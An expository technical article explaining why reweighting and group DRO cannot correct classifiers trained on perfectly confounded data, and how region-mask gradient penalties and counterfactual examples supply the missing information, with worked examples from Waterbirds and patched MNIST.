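# Perfectly confounded training data: what masks and counterfactual examples supply when reweighting has no counterexamples to use

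## What it means for a shortcut to match the label in every training example

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples how to label new ones. It picks up whatever features predict the label in those examples, which can include features unrelated to the task. Researchers call these spurious features, confounders or shortcuts. Shortcuts do the most harm when they match the label in every training example, because a model that has learned the shortcut can then fit the labels as well as one that has learned the task.

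Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built such a case in *Right for the Right Reasons* using MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They added a gray patch, four pixels by four, to a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the patch's shade is 255 − 25*y* for the digit *y*, where 0 is black and 255 is white, so every 0 has a white patch and every 9 has a dark patch of shade 30. In the test images, the shade is random. A small neural network trained on these images classified 99.6% of the training images correctly, but only 55% of the test images. The same network trained on ordinary digits scored 98% in training and 96% on the test, so the patch would have looked like an improvement from training accuracy alone. A network that used only the patch would score about 10% on random shades, so this one had evidently learned some mixture of shade and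 shape.

### Groups, counterexamples and worst-group accuracy

The shape of the digit is the core feature here, and the shade is the shortcut. *DDB* (2025) distinguishes the two by causation. Core features determine the correct label, while spurious features happen to correlate with it because of how the dataset was assembled. A list of images and labels doesn't record this difference.

The remaining terms are easiest to see with two labels and two shortcut values. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the shortcut. A group consists of all examples that share one label and one shortcut value, which gives four groups. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists their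 sizes in the training set:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | 3,498 | 184 |
| **Waterbird** | 56 | 1,057 |

In most images, the background matches the bird. The other 240 are counterexamples, where using the background as a shortcut gives the wrong label.

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the model parameters θ that minimize the average loss ℓ over all *n* training examples:

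$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

A rule that uses only the background gets 240 of the 4,795 training images wrong, an error of 5%, but those errors include every waterbird on land. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups in the test set, reveals this failure. The background rule scores 95% on average and 0% on its worst group. Trained networks are rarely that extreme, but the ERM networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained with standard settings reached 97.3% on average and only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups.

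The minimum has to be taken over every combination of label and shortcut value, as in the formula in *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025). The test set must include even the combinations missing from the training data, or the score won't show the failure it is supposed to detect.

### Three degrees of confounding

Papers often describe a correlation as extreme or perfect without saying which cells of the table are empty. Surner and colleagues, for instance, use "perfect spurious correlation" for training data in which certain groups are absent, and that wording covers one empty group as well as two. The cases differ a good deal in what the labels can still teach. Deleting images from Waterbirds produces all of them:

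| Situation | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong correlation with counterexamples | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 |
| One empty group | 3,498 | 184 | 0 | 1,057 |
| Perfect confounding | 3,498 | 0 | 0 | 1,057 |

When the correlation is strong but not perfect, a few training examples still have labels that don't match the shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tests a more extreme case than most. In one of its designs, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of just 800 training images, so each of the two minority groups has eight images. A model can easily memorize eight images, but they are still evidence against the shortcut.

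One group is empty when a shortcut value appears in only one class but some examples of that class lack it. For example, a copyright tag might appear only on photographs of horses, while many horse photographs have no tag. In the Waterbirds version, land backgrounds occur only with landbirds, and 184 landbirds are on water. A rule that uses only the background gets those 184 wrong, so the labels rule it out. But the labels can't distinguish "call it a waterbird if it looks like one" from "call it a waterbird if it looks like one and the background is water", because the two rules agree on every remaining training image and differ only on waterbirds on land.

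An assumption about how images arise can settle that question. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) assume that the log-probability of an image within its group is, up to a constant, the sum of one term for the bird and one for the background. If waterbirds on land are missing, their log-probability can then be calculated from the other three groups: take waterbirds on water, subtract landbirds on water, and add landbirds on land. When they deleted each of the four Waterbirds groups in turn, their method averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy. Group DRO, a method described below that trains on the worst group in the data, averaged 42.3%, down from 87.3% with all groups present. Two of the four deletions remove a large group, so these averages do not measure the loss of rare counterexamples alone.

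Perfect confounding makes that arithmetic impossible, because only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water remain, and no sum or difference of those two groups isolates the effect of the background. Mahajan and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, a group cannot be recovered if such sums cannot produce it. The background-only rule also makes no training errors. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses this as its criterion for complete correlation, requiring that a classifier based on the spurious feature alone can reach zero loss. The criterion is useful because a dataset with only one empty group does not meet it.

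The table for the patched digits is larger, with ten rows for the digits and ten columns for the shades. All the training images fall in the ten groups on the diagonal, and the other 90 of the 100 groups are empty. Each column has only one occupied cell, so the shade *s* determines the label by the formula *y* = (255 − *s*)/25. The patch's corner is chosen at random and carries no information about the label.

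Ten classes also allow many degrees of partial confounding. Suppose some of the 3s carried the shade that belongs to the 8s. The shade would no longer determine every label, so the data would not be perfectly confounded. But a model could still fit every training example by using shape for images with that shade and the patch for all others. Counterexamples involving one shade therefore need not stop a model from relying on the rest.

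### What the standard remedies do when every group has examples

Reweighting, subsampling and group DRO all give counterexamples more influence on training, and their usual forms require a group label for each example.

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight, commonly the inverse of its group's share of the data. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of about 86 and a landbird on land about 1.4, so all four groups count equally in the total loss. The background-only rule is wrong on two of the four groups, so its error rises from 5% unweighted to 50% weighted, and training strongly penalizes it. Sagawa and colleagues instead sampled each group with equal probability, which has the same effect on average.

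Subsampling equalizes group sizes by leaving images out. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), as Delzer and Bender describe it, first trains a network by ERM and then retrains only the last layer on a set in which all groups have the same size. The hope is that the earlier layers already detect the core feature and that only the last layer relies too much on the shortcut. Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, so a balanced subset of the Waterbirds training data has 4 × 56 = 224 images, and one drawn from Delzer and Bender's 800 images has 32.

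Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average with a maximum. Its objective, in the form Sagawa and colleagues gave it, is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

where *L*<sub>g</sub> is the average loss over the training examples of group *g*. Taking the maximum outright at every step makes training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight *q*<sub>g</sub> for each group, with the weights summing to one, and shifts them gradually toward the groups that are doing badly. One step goes as follows:

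1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of a step size times the loss, then rescale all weights so that they again sum to one.
4. Update the model by gradient descent, scaling the update by the group's new weight.

Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, write the weight update for all groups at once, with η for the step size:

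$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp(\eta L_g)}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'} \exp(\eta L_{g'})}$$

In an example with four groups of weight 0.25, three have a loss of 0.1 and waterbirds on land have a loss of 2. With η = 0.5, a single update raises the weight of waterbirds on land to 0.46 and lowers each of the others to 0.18. (Real step sizes are far smaller; Bartelds and colleagues tried 0.001 and 0.0001.) As the model improves on waterbirds on land, their loss falls and their weight stops growing relative to the rest. The rule assumes losses are comparable between groups. In speech recognition, where the groups are languages, Bartelds and colleagues found that a language can have a high loss just because its recordings are long, and so draw weight away from languages that need it more.

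Group DRO protects against changes in the proportions of the training groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) describes it as preparing for the worst test distribution among all mixtures of those groups. For example, waterbirds on land could make up 1% of the training data and half of the test data, and the objective would account for that change. No such mixture includes a group with no training examples, so no choice of weights can fix perfectly confounded data.

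Even when every group has training examples, a large network can memorize those in the minority groups. Once the loss is close to zero in every group, so is the highest group loss, which group DRO minimizes, and the method has little left to correct. Without extra regularization, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM and group DRO models both scored 41.1% on the worst group of CelebA, a set of celebrity faces grouped by hair color and gender. With a strong penalty on the size of the network's parameters, group DRO scored 86.7% and ERM scored 37.8%.

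With regularization tuned for each method, they obtained these worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset and groups | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: bird type × background | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA: hair color × gender | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI: relation between two sentences × presence of a negation word | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Reweighting did slightly worse than ERM on MultiNLI, so equal weights don't guarantee an improvement. But the gains are large on the two image datasets, and they depend on rather few counterexamples. The smallest group has 56 images in Waterbirds and 1,387 in CelebA.

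### Why a validation set from the same source hides the problem

Developers normally catch a bad model by testing it on a validation set, examples held out from training. If the held-out examples come from the same source, they carry the same shortcut. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with cows photographed on grass and camels photographed on sand. A classifier that recognizes the animal and one that recognizes the background both get every training and held-out image right. A single labeled photograph of a cow in the desert would distinguish the two classifiers, but more images of the same kind would not.

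The Waterbirds validation set has many counterexamples to the shortcut because Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds. They warn that a validation set in a typical application would be skewed like the training data. Their 1,199 validation images include 133 waterbirds on land; with the training proportions, there would be about 14. In Delzer and Bender's 200 validation images, each minority group has two, so accuracy on such a group can only be 0, 50 or 100%. Under perfect confounding these groups are empty, and worst-group accuracy on the validation set covers only groups where the shortcut works.

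If a study removes all counterexamples from the training data but uses some in validation to choose its settings, the method gets help that a perfectly confounded dataset would not provide, which limits how far one can trust the reported result. Mahajan and colleagues deleted the same groups from both the training and validation data. Ross and colleagues advise against using validation accuracy to choose the strength of their method when the training and validation sets share a confound. For the same reason, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) replaces validation accuracy with a teacher's judgments of altered images.

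### Two kinds of information from outside the labels

A region mask marks which input positions in one training example should not affect the prediction, such as the sixteen pixels of the gray patch. Training can then include an explanation penalty, a loss term that penalizes the model for giving importance to the marked positions.

A counterfactual example is a copy of an example with one feature changed and the label set to what the task then requires. For instance, a copy of a handwritten 3 might have the patch shade of an 8 but keep the label 3. The copy is a counterexample to the shortcut and belongs to a previously empty group.

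## Why reweighting and group DRO cannot break the tie

Reweighting and group DRO work by giving counterexamples more influence. Perfectly confounded data contains none, and a rule that makes no errors has the same loss under any weighting of the examples.

Suppose one rule, *f*<sub>core</sub>, labels digits by their shape and another, *f*<sub>short</sub>, labels them by the shade of the patch, and both fit every training example with a loss of zero. Give each example *i* any weight *w*<sub>i</sub> that is not negative. Then

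$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell(f_{\text{short}}; x_i, y_i) \;=\; \sum_i w_i\,\ell(f_{\text{core}}; x_i, y_i) \;=\; 0$$

Losses can't be negative, so zero is the minimum, and both rules reach it under every choice of weights. For some weighting to put the core rule ahead, the shortcut rule would need a higher loss than the core rule on at least one example, and that example would be a counterexample. (Most networks train on cross-entropy, a loss that approaches zero as the correct outputs grow more confident but never gets there. The two rules then share a lower limit instead of a minimum.)

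The argument also applies to resampling, since drawing an example twice as often is like doubling its weight, and leaving it out sets its weight to zero. It also applies to methods that choose weights without group labels, such as Just Train Twice, which Delzer and Bender describe as training a weaker model first and then giving extra weight to the examples that model got wrong. In ordinary biased data, many of those examples are counterexamples to the shortcut, but perfectly confounded data has no counterexamples because the shortcut rule gets every training example right.

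Group labels add no information here either. If the training data contains only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, the group label repeats the bird label, and group weights become class weights.

Group DRO has the same problem because it takes its maximum only over groups that have examples. The shortcut rule has zero loss in each of these groups, so the maximum is also zero. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) prove a related result for data from several sources in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Under standard regularity conditions, a solution that minimizes the worst loss over the sources is also a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of some weighted sum of their losses. This kind of worst-case training is therefore a form of reweighting in which the algorithm finds the weights.

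An empty group has no average loss to include in group DRO's maximum and no examples for the algorithm to sample. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that when group DRO leaves out a group, either the ERM solution is also optimal for the incomplete objective, or some optimal solution does worse than ERM on the missing group. In the perfectly confounded version of Waterbirds, the background rule is optimal for group DRO and mislabels every bird in the two missing groups.

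### The support condition

Statistics has a general version of this limit. Importance weighting estimates an average under a target distribution *q* from examples drawn from another distribution *p*. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, write the identity behind it as

$$\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,f(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_q[f(x)]$$

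The ratio is defined only where *p*(*x*) is above zero. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) notes that the support of *q* (the set of inputs where its density is not zero) has to lie within the support of *p*. In causal inference, this is the positivity condition.

Reweighting cannot correct perfectly confounded Waterbirds data because two of the four groups have no training examples. Suppose each group makes up a quarter of the target distribution, but half the training examples are landbirds on land and the other half are waterbirds on water. The two groups with examples each get a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, while the two empty groups would need a weight of 0.25/0, which is undefined. A rule that classifies birds by background therefore has a reweighted training error of 0%, although its error on the target distribution is 50%.

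*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four cases: the training and test supports match, the training support is wider, the test support is wider, or the two partly overlap. Ordinary importance weighting handles the first two. The paper's extension handles the others by splitting the test support into a part that the training data cover and a part that they don't, then calculating the loss on the uncovered part directly from validation examples found there. For Waterbirds, those examples would be labeled photographs of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, which are the counterexamples missing from the training data.

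The worst case could instead include distributions with new inputs. Jo and colleagues do this for small groups whose few examples may represent them badly. They point out that worst-case sets defined by an *f*-divergence, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ, contain only reweightings of the observed examples. They use a Wasserstein distance instead, which lets each example move slightly within the network's internal representation while keeping its label. These moves can leave the training support. But the distance treats all directions in that representation alike, so it cannot single out changes to the background from changes to the bird, and the method keeps the original list of groups.

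### A worked example

Take 1,000 training examples in two classes of 500, with a shortcut that has two values. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, use the inverse-share weights described earlier. Dividing them by the number of groups makes them average one, which gives an example in a group of *n*<sub>g</sub> the weight

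$$w_g = \frac{1000}{4\,n_g}$$

| Counterexamples per class | Weight of each counterexample | Weight of each other example | Shortcut rule's error, unweighted | Shortcut rule's error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 0.53 | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 50 | 0.51 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 0 | undefined | 1 (balancing the two filled groups) | 0% | 0% |

As long as each class has at least one counterexample, group balancing gives the counterexamples half the total weight, so the shortcut rule's weighted error stays at 50%. Once no counterexamples remain, that error drops to zero. Balancing the two remaining groups then gives every example a weight of one, which is ordinary ERM.

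The 50% becomes less trustworthy well before that. The effective sample size, a common measure of how many equally weighted examples a weighted set is equivalent to, is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It falls from 190 with 25 counterexamples per class to 40 with five and 8 with one. *Weighted Risk Invariance* describes the same weakness, noting that density ratios tend to have a high maximum and a high variance, so the method needs more data. In Delzer and Bender's 800-image training sets, a counterexample would have a weight of 25.

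So far we have assumed that the core rule is perfect. Suppose instead that it is right only 95% of the time, because some digits are illegible or some labels are wrong, and that its errors are spread evenly over the groups. Its error is then 5% with or without weights. With 25 counterexamples per class, the shortcut's unweighted error is also 5%, but weighting raises it to 50%. With five per class, the shortcut has the lower unweighted error, 1% against 5%, but the core rule has the lower error after weighting.

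With no counterexamples, the shortcut rule makes no training errors and the core rule makes 50, and no choice of weights can make the core rule fit better than the shortcut. The weighting most favorable to the core rule would give zero weight to the 50 examples it gets wrong, which only restores the tie. Group DRO also favors the shortcut, because the core rule has a 5% error in both groups that contain examples and the shortcut has none in either. A better optimizer wouldn't help, because the objective favors the wrong rule.

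In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) analyze a regression problem with the same structure. Several irrelevant inputs equal the target *y* exactly, and the one relevant input equals *y* plus random noise. A linear model can fit such data without error only if it gives the relevant input a coefficient of zero. Assigning any positive weights to the examples does not change this.

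### What settles the choice instead

Training does not always end at the shortcut. When two rules fit equally well, the outcome depends on the network's initial parameters, the regularization, the optimizer's path and how easy each feature is to learn. Ross and colleagues' network, for example, learned something about shape despite the patches. A surprisingly high group DRO score on decoy digits, which a later section examines, would therefore not refute the argument.

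The best-known of these influences is simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured it on data where several features each predict the label. They define a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. One of their datasets places a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small color photograph from CIFAR-10. The images in one class show a zero above a car, and those in the other show a one above a truck.

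All four network architectures tested on these pairs relied only on the digit. Shuffling the photographs between examples had no effect on the predictions, while shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance. One of the architectures reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone, so they were not too hard to learn. In a dataset of abstract features, networks relied on one simple feature and ignored 249 more complex ones.

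Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. Each input has one coordinate whose sign gives the label, a second on which one class lies between two clusters of the other, and many noise coordinates. Training makes the weights on the first coordinate large and leaves those on the second close to their random starting values, although either coordinate is enough to determine the label.

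This bias favors the simpler feature, whether that is the shortcut or the core feature. The shade of a patch is surely simpler than the shape of a digit, so in that case the bias favors the shortcut. Delzer and Bender accordingly expected less damage from gender as a shortcut for hair color than from their other shortcuts, because recognizing gender requires combining many facial features.

Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex ones predict the label better. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time and the complex ones 100%, but the networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95% test accuracy. Neither ensembles nor adversarial training, which trains on deliberately perturbed inputs, made networks use the complex features in these datasets.

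But the bias depends on the training procedure. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the paired images with a spectral analysis of training that treats the top ranks as the most important features, and reports networks that do respond to the photographs. That would be useful for perfectly confounded data because a network that has learned both features has the core feature available, although someone would still have to specify which feature it should use.

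Network size also affects how well reweighting works. In their 2020 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on CelebA with the minority groups weighted up. The smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit every training example had worst-group errors above 60%. They argue that a large network can fit the data by using the shortcut and memorizing the exceptions, and that training tends to favor solutions that require memorizing fewer examples. In the worked example with 25 counterexamples per class, a network that relies on the shortcut must memorize 50 examples. Without counterexamples, it has none to memorize, while a network that relies on a core feature that is right 95% of the time must still memorize 50.

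Weights can also lose their effect in large networks for reasons unrelated to confounding. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 5,000 images of each, weighting the classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly shifted the predictions. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. A result for linear models inspired the experiment. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin, whose position depends only on where the examples lie. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later developed a theory for deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

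A penalty on large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, as did batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. Dropout, which switches off random units, did not. Byrd and Lipton used class weights, and group weights reduce to class weights under perfect confounding. Regularization can therefore restore some of the effect of group weights, but that effect is mainly to shift predictions toward one class, and the weights carry no information about which feature to use.

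### Groups and environments that hide the difference

Counterexamples in the training data don't help group DRO if the groups are badly chosen. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, show this with two groups that each mix several combinations of shortcut and label. With 400 examples per group, their proportions come to:

| | Shortcut 0, label 0 | Shortcut 0, label 1 | Shortcut 1, label 0 | Shortcut 1, label 1 |
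|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| **Group 2** | 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A quarter of the examples are counterexamples, far more than in Waterbirds. But the shortcut is right on 300 of the 400 examples in each group, so its accuracy is 75% however the groups are weighted. Raising the weight of group 2 increases the influence of its 100 counterexamples, but it equally increases the influence of the 200 examples in which shortcut and label are both 0. If each of the four columns were its own group, equal weights would lower the shortcut's accuracy to 50%. Zhou and colleagues instead weight examples within groups as well as the groups themselves, which made models more robust on image and text tasks. This is still a form of reweighting, so it depends on the data containing those 200 counterexamples.

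Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, uses differences between data sources in place of group labels. The training data come in several environments, such as different hospitals or countries. IRM looks for a representation Φ of the input for which one classifier is the best possible in every environment. For common losses this means that the representation must predict the label equally well everywhere:

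$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for any two environments *e* and *e′* and any value *h* that occurs in both. In practice, training minimizes the usual loss plus a penalty for departing from this condition.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the idea on digits colored red or green, with label 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and label 1 for 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape predicts the recorded label only 75% of the time. Color disagrees with the recorded label in 20% of the images in one training environment and 10% in the other. A red digit therefore has label 1 about 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second, so color fails the condition. Shape meets it because it predicts the label equally well in both environments.

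If both disagreement rates are zero, red always means label 1 in both environments, so IRM's penalty no longer counts against the color shortcut. Predicting from color also gives no training errors, while predicting from shape gives a 25% error rate, so IRM's ordinary loss favors color.

Dividing the data differently doesn't help. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random subsets of one dataset follow the same distribution and so don't provide diverse environments. Splitting by some other variable can make environments differ, but any subset of a perfectly confounded dataset is also perfectly confounded. Data from a second hospital would help if the shortcut were weaker or reversed there, because the pooled data would then contain counterexamples.

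Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues measured how much a shortcut's strength must vary between training environments for IRM to help in text classification (*Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, 2026). They combined three datasets with three ways of generating a shortcut and made its strength differ between two training environments. On test data where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label, IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. Even a small difference in strength often brought some benefit. With no difference, the environments are statistically identical and IRM reduces to ERM.

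A perfect correlation in one environment is tolerable if another environment has exceptions. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews so that the name always matched the sentiment in one environment and matched it 85% of the time in the other. With a strong penalty, IRM correctly classified 67.1% of reviews with a misleading name, compared with 57.4% for ERM, but accuracy on reviews without an inserted name fell from 75.9% to 71.6%.

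### What each correction method needs

Delzer and Bender compare several correction methods and set out what data each one requires. The last two columns of the table apply those requirements to training data with one empty group and to perfectly confounded data:

| Method | What it needs | One empty group | Perfect confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Examples from every group, with group labels for all training and validation examples | Protects only the filled groups | Cannot correct the shortcut |
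| Deep feature reweighting | A set with equally many examples from every group | Needs examples from elsewhere | Needs examples from elsewhere |
| Concept-vector methods | One class with and without the shortcut, with labels for its presence | Usable | No usable vector |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | A generator of altered images and an unbiased teacher | Usable | Usable |

Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, using a second dataset that must contain counterexamples. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) assumes that such a dataset exists, typically much smaller than the main training set. The main training set could be perfectly confounded, but the counterexamples would then have to come from elsewhere.

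Concept-vector methods look for a direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tested two methods from the Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) family. One removes that direction from the activations, and the other trains the network to be less sensitive to it. Both find the direction by comparing images with and without the shortcut, which should all come from the same class. Horse photographs would be enough if only some had the copyright tag, and the original ClArC work studied a similar setting, in which one combination of class and shortcut had no images. Under perfect confounding, every image with the tag is a horse and every image without it is something else. The comparison would then yield a direction that mixes the tag with the horse, and removing it could remove information the network uses to recognize horses.

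Finding group labels automatically doesn't change these requirements. Delzer and Bender used Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters heatmaps of the pixels that mattered to each prediction to sort images by the strategy the network used. This method can label the images in a small group, but it can't add images to an empty one.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation is the only method in their comparison that works when the shortcut matches every label. It generates altered copies of the training images, and a teacher, in practice a human expert, labels each copy, which adds new information about the task. Heo and colleagues make the same case for region masks, arguing that labeled data often leave the task underspecified and that marking the irrelevant parts of each example helps to specify it.

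## What a region mask and a counterfactual example add

The core rule and the shortcut rule fit perfectly confounded data equally well, so someone who knows the task has to indicate which is right. A region mask requires that, around the training inputs, the model's prediction not change when the marked positions change. A counterfactual example gives the right answer for a new input.

*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) treats knowledge about how a model should behave as a constraint that shrinks the set of models training can choose from. For a mask, the constraint is that the model's gradient at the marked positions stays close to zero. Choosing from a smaller set takes fewer labeled examples, but if the constraint is wrong, the set may no longer contain a good model. Counterfactual examples also shrink the set by ruling out every model that mislabels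 them.

### Two equal inputs in a linear model

In this example, a core feature *c* and a shortcut *s* both equal the label *y*, which is −1 or 1, on every training example. A linear model predicts *w*<sub>c</sub>*c* + *w*<sub>s</sub>*s*, and it fits the training data exactly if and only if *w*<sub>c</sub> + *w*<sub>s</sub> = 1. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both qualify. The solution with the smallest norm, which gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero, is (1/2, 1/2). On an input with *c* = 1 and *s* = −1, this model outputs 0, which is the boundary between the classes.

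A mask on *s* asks for a zero gradient with respect to *s*. In a linear model that gradient is *w*<sub>s</sub> at every input, so the penalized squared error is

$$(w_c + w_s - 1)^2 + \lambda w_s^2$$

For any λ above zero, this expression reaches zero only at (1, 0).

The counterfactual example *c* = 1, *s* = −1, *y* = 1 adds a second equation, *w*<sub>c</sub> − *w*<sub>s</sub> = 1. Together with the first equation, it also gives (*w*<sub>c</sub>, *w*<sub>s</sub>) = (1, 0).

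An editor could instead change the core feature and flip the label, which gives the example *c* = −1, *s* = 1, *y* = −1. Its equation is the same one multiplied by −1. Text datasets often use this kind of edit. For example, annotators rewrite a film review until its sentiment reverses. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) interprets the edit causally, with the designers intervening on the label while the editors hold everything else constant. This cuts the link between the label and the spurious feature. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) proves a more general version for many noisy core and spurious features. Least squares on the original data puts weight on both kinds, but adding edits that change only the core features brings the spurious weights to zero.

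A pair of examples can also constrain the gradient directly. In *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020) subtract one input of a counterfactual pair from the other and train the model's gradient to point along the difference. If the pair goes from *c* = −1, *s* = 1 to *c* = 1, *s* = 1, the difference is (2, 0), so the gradient should have no component along *s*, which is the same condition a mask on *s* would impose.

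One counterfactual example is enough here only because the core feature is perfect. If *c* equals *y* plus random noise with variance 0.1, the least-squares weights depend on how common the counterfactual examples are:

| Share of examples in which *s* has the wrong sign | Weight on *c* | Weight on *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0 |

When counterexamples make up 1% of the training data, the model still relies mainly on the shortcut. But every group now has examples, so weighting the four groups equally has the same effect as raising the share of counterexamples to 50%.

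### The input-gradient penalty

Neural networks are not linear, so their gradients differ from one input to the next. Ross and colleagues penalize the gradient at each training example. Their mask is a matrix *A* in which *A*<sub>nd</sub> is 1 if position *d* is irrelevant in example *n*, and they minimize

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 +\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

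The first term is the usual cross-entropy, where ŷ<sub>nk</sub> is the probability the model gives to class *k*. The second is the explanation penalty, and the third discourages large parameters. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ<sub>1</sub> so that the first two terms are similar in size, and they mostly set it to 1,000.

The region-mask penalty shrinks gradients at irrelevant positions and leaves those at relevant positions alone, because a good model can have small gradients far from its decision boundary and nobody knows in advance how large the relevant gradients should be. The method uses a soft penalty instead of deleting the marked positions because human masks can be imprecise.

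Penalizing the gradient of the log-probabilities worked better than penalizing the gradient of the probabilities. With two classes, a probability *p* and a raw score *z*, the gradient of *p* is *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of *z*, and this factor approaches zero as the model grows confident. The gradient of the summed log-probabilities is (1 − 2*p*) times the gradient of *z*, a factor that approaches 1 in magnitude. The model becomes confident on most training examples, so a penalty on the gradient of the probabilities would hardly affect them.

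Ross and colleagues first tried the penalty on a small perfectly confounded dataset. In one class of five-by-five color images, the four corners have the same color and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ. In the other class, neither is true. Ordinary training learned the corner rule from every random start. Once a mask marked the corners as irrelevant, the network switched to the top row. This took about 1,000 masked examples, 5% of the data, or only 50 if every training batch included some of them. However, the evidence for the switch was the location of the network's largest gradients, which the penalty acts on directly.

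### When the gradient is zero only at the training points

A model can satisfy the penalty perfectly and still use nothing but the shortcut. Return to the inputs *c* and *s*, and consider the rule

$$f(c,s) = \frac{3s - s^3}{2}$$

This rule outputs 1 at *s* = 1 and −1 at *s* = −1, so it fits every label. Its slope in *s* is 3(1 − *s*²)/2, which is zero at both training values, so the penalty is also zero. But at *c* = 1, *s* = −1 it outputs −1, which is wrong. The counterfactual example from the linear case would reveal this error.

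Heo and colleagues analyze this weakness in their Theorem 1. They model the learned function as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which a length scale for each input sets how quickly the function can vary. The second of two inputs is the shortcut, and training requires a zero gradient along it at every training point. The inverse squared length scale has a prior distribution with mean α/β, so a small α/β means smooth functions. If the shortcut then moves by δ, the theorem gives

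$$f(x + [0,\delta]) - f(x) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\!\left(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\right)$$

where Θ gives only the order of growth. In words, the output still changes away from the training points, and making the change small requires a small α/β. The proof relies on approximations, such as steps much shorter than the distance to any training point. The theorem is therefore better evidence for what the change depends on than for its exact size.

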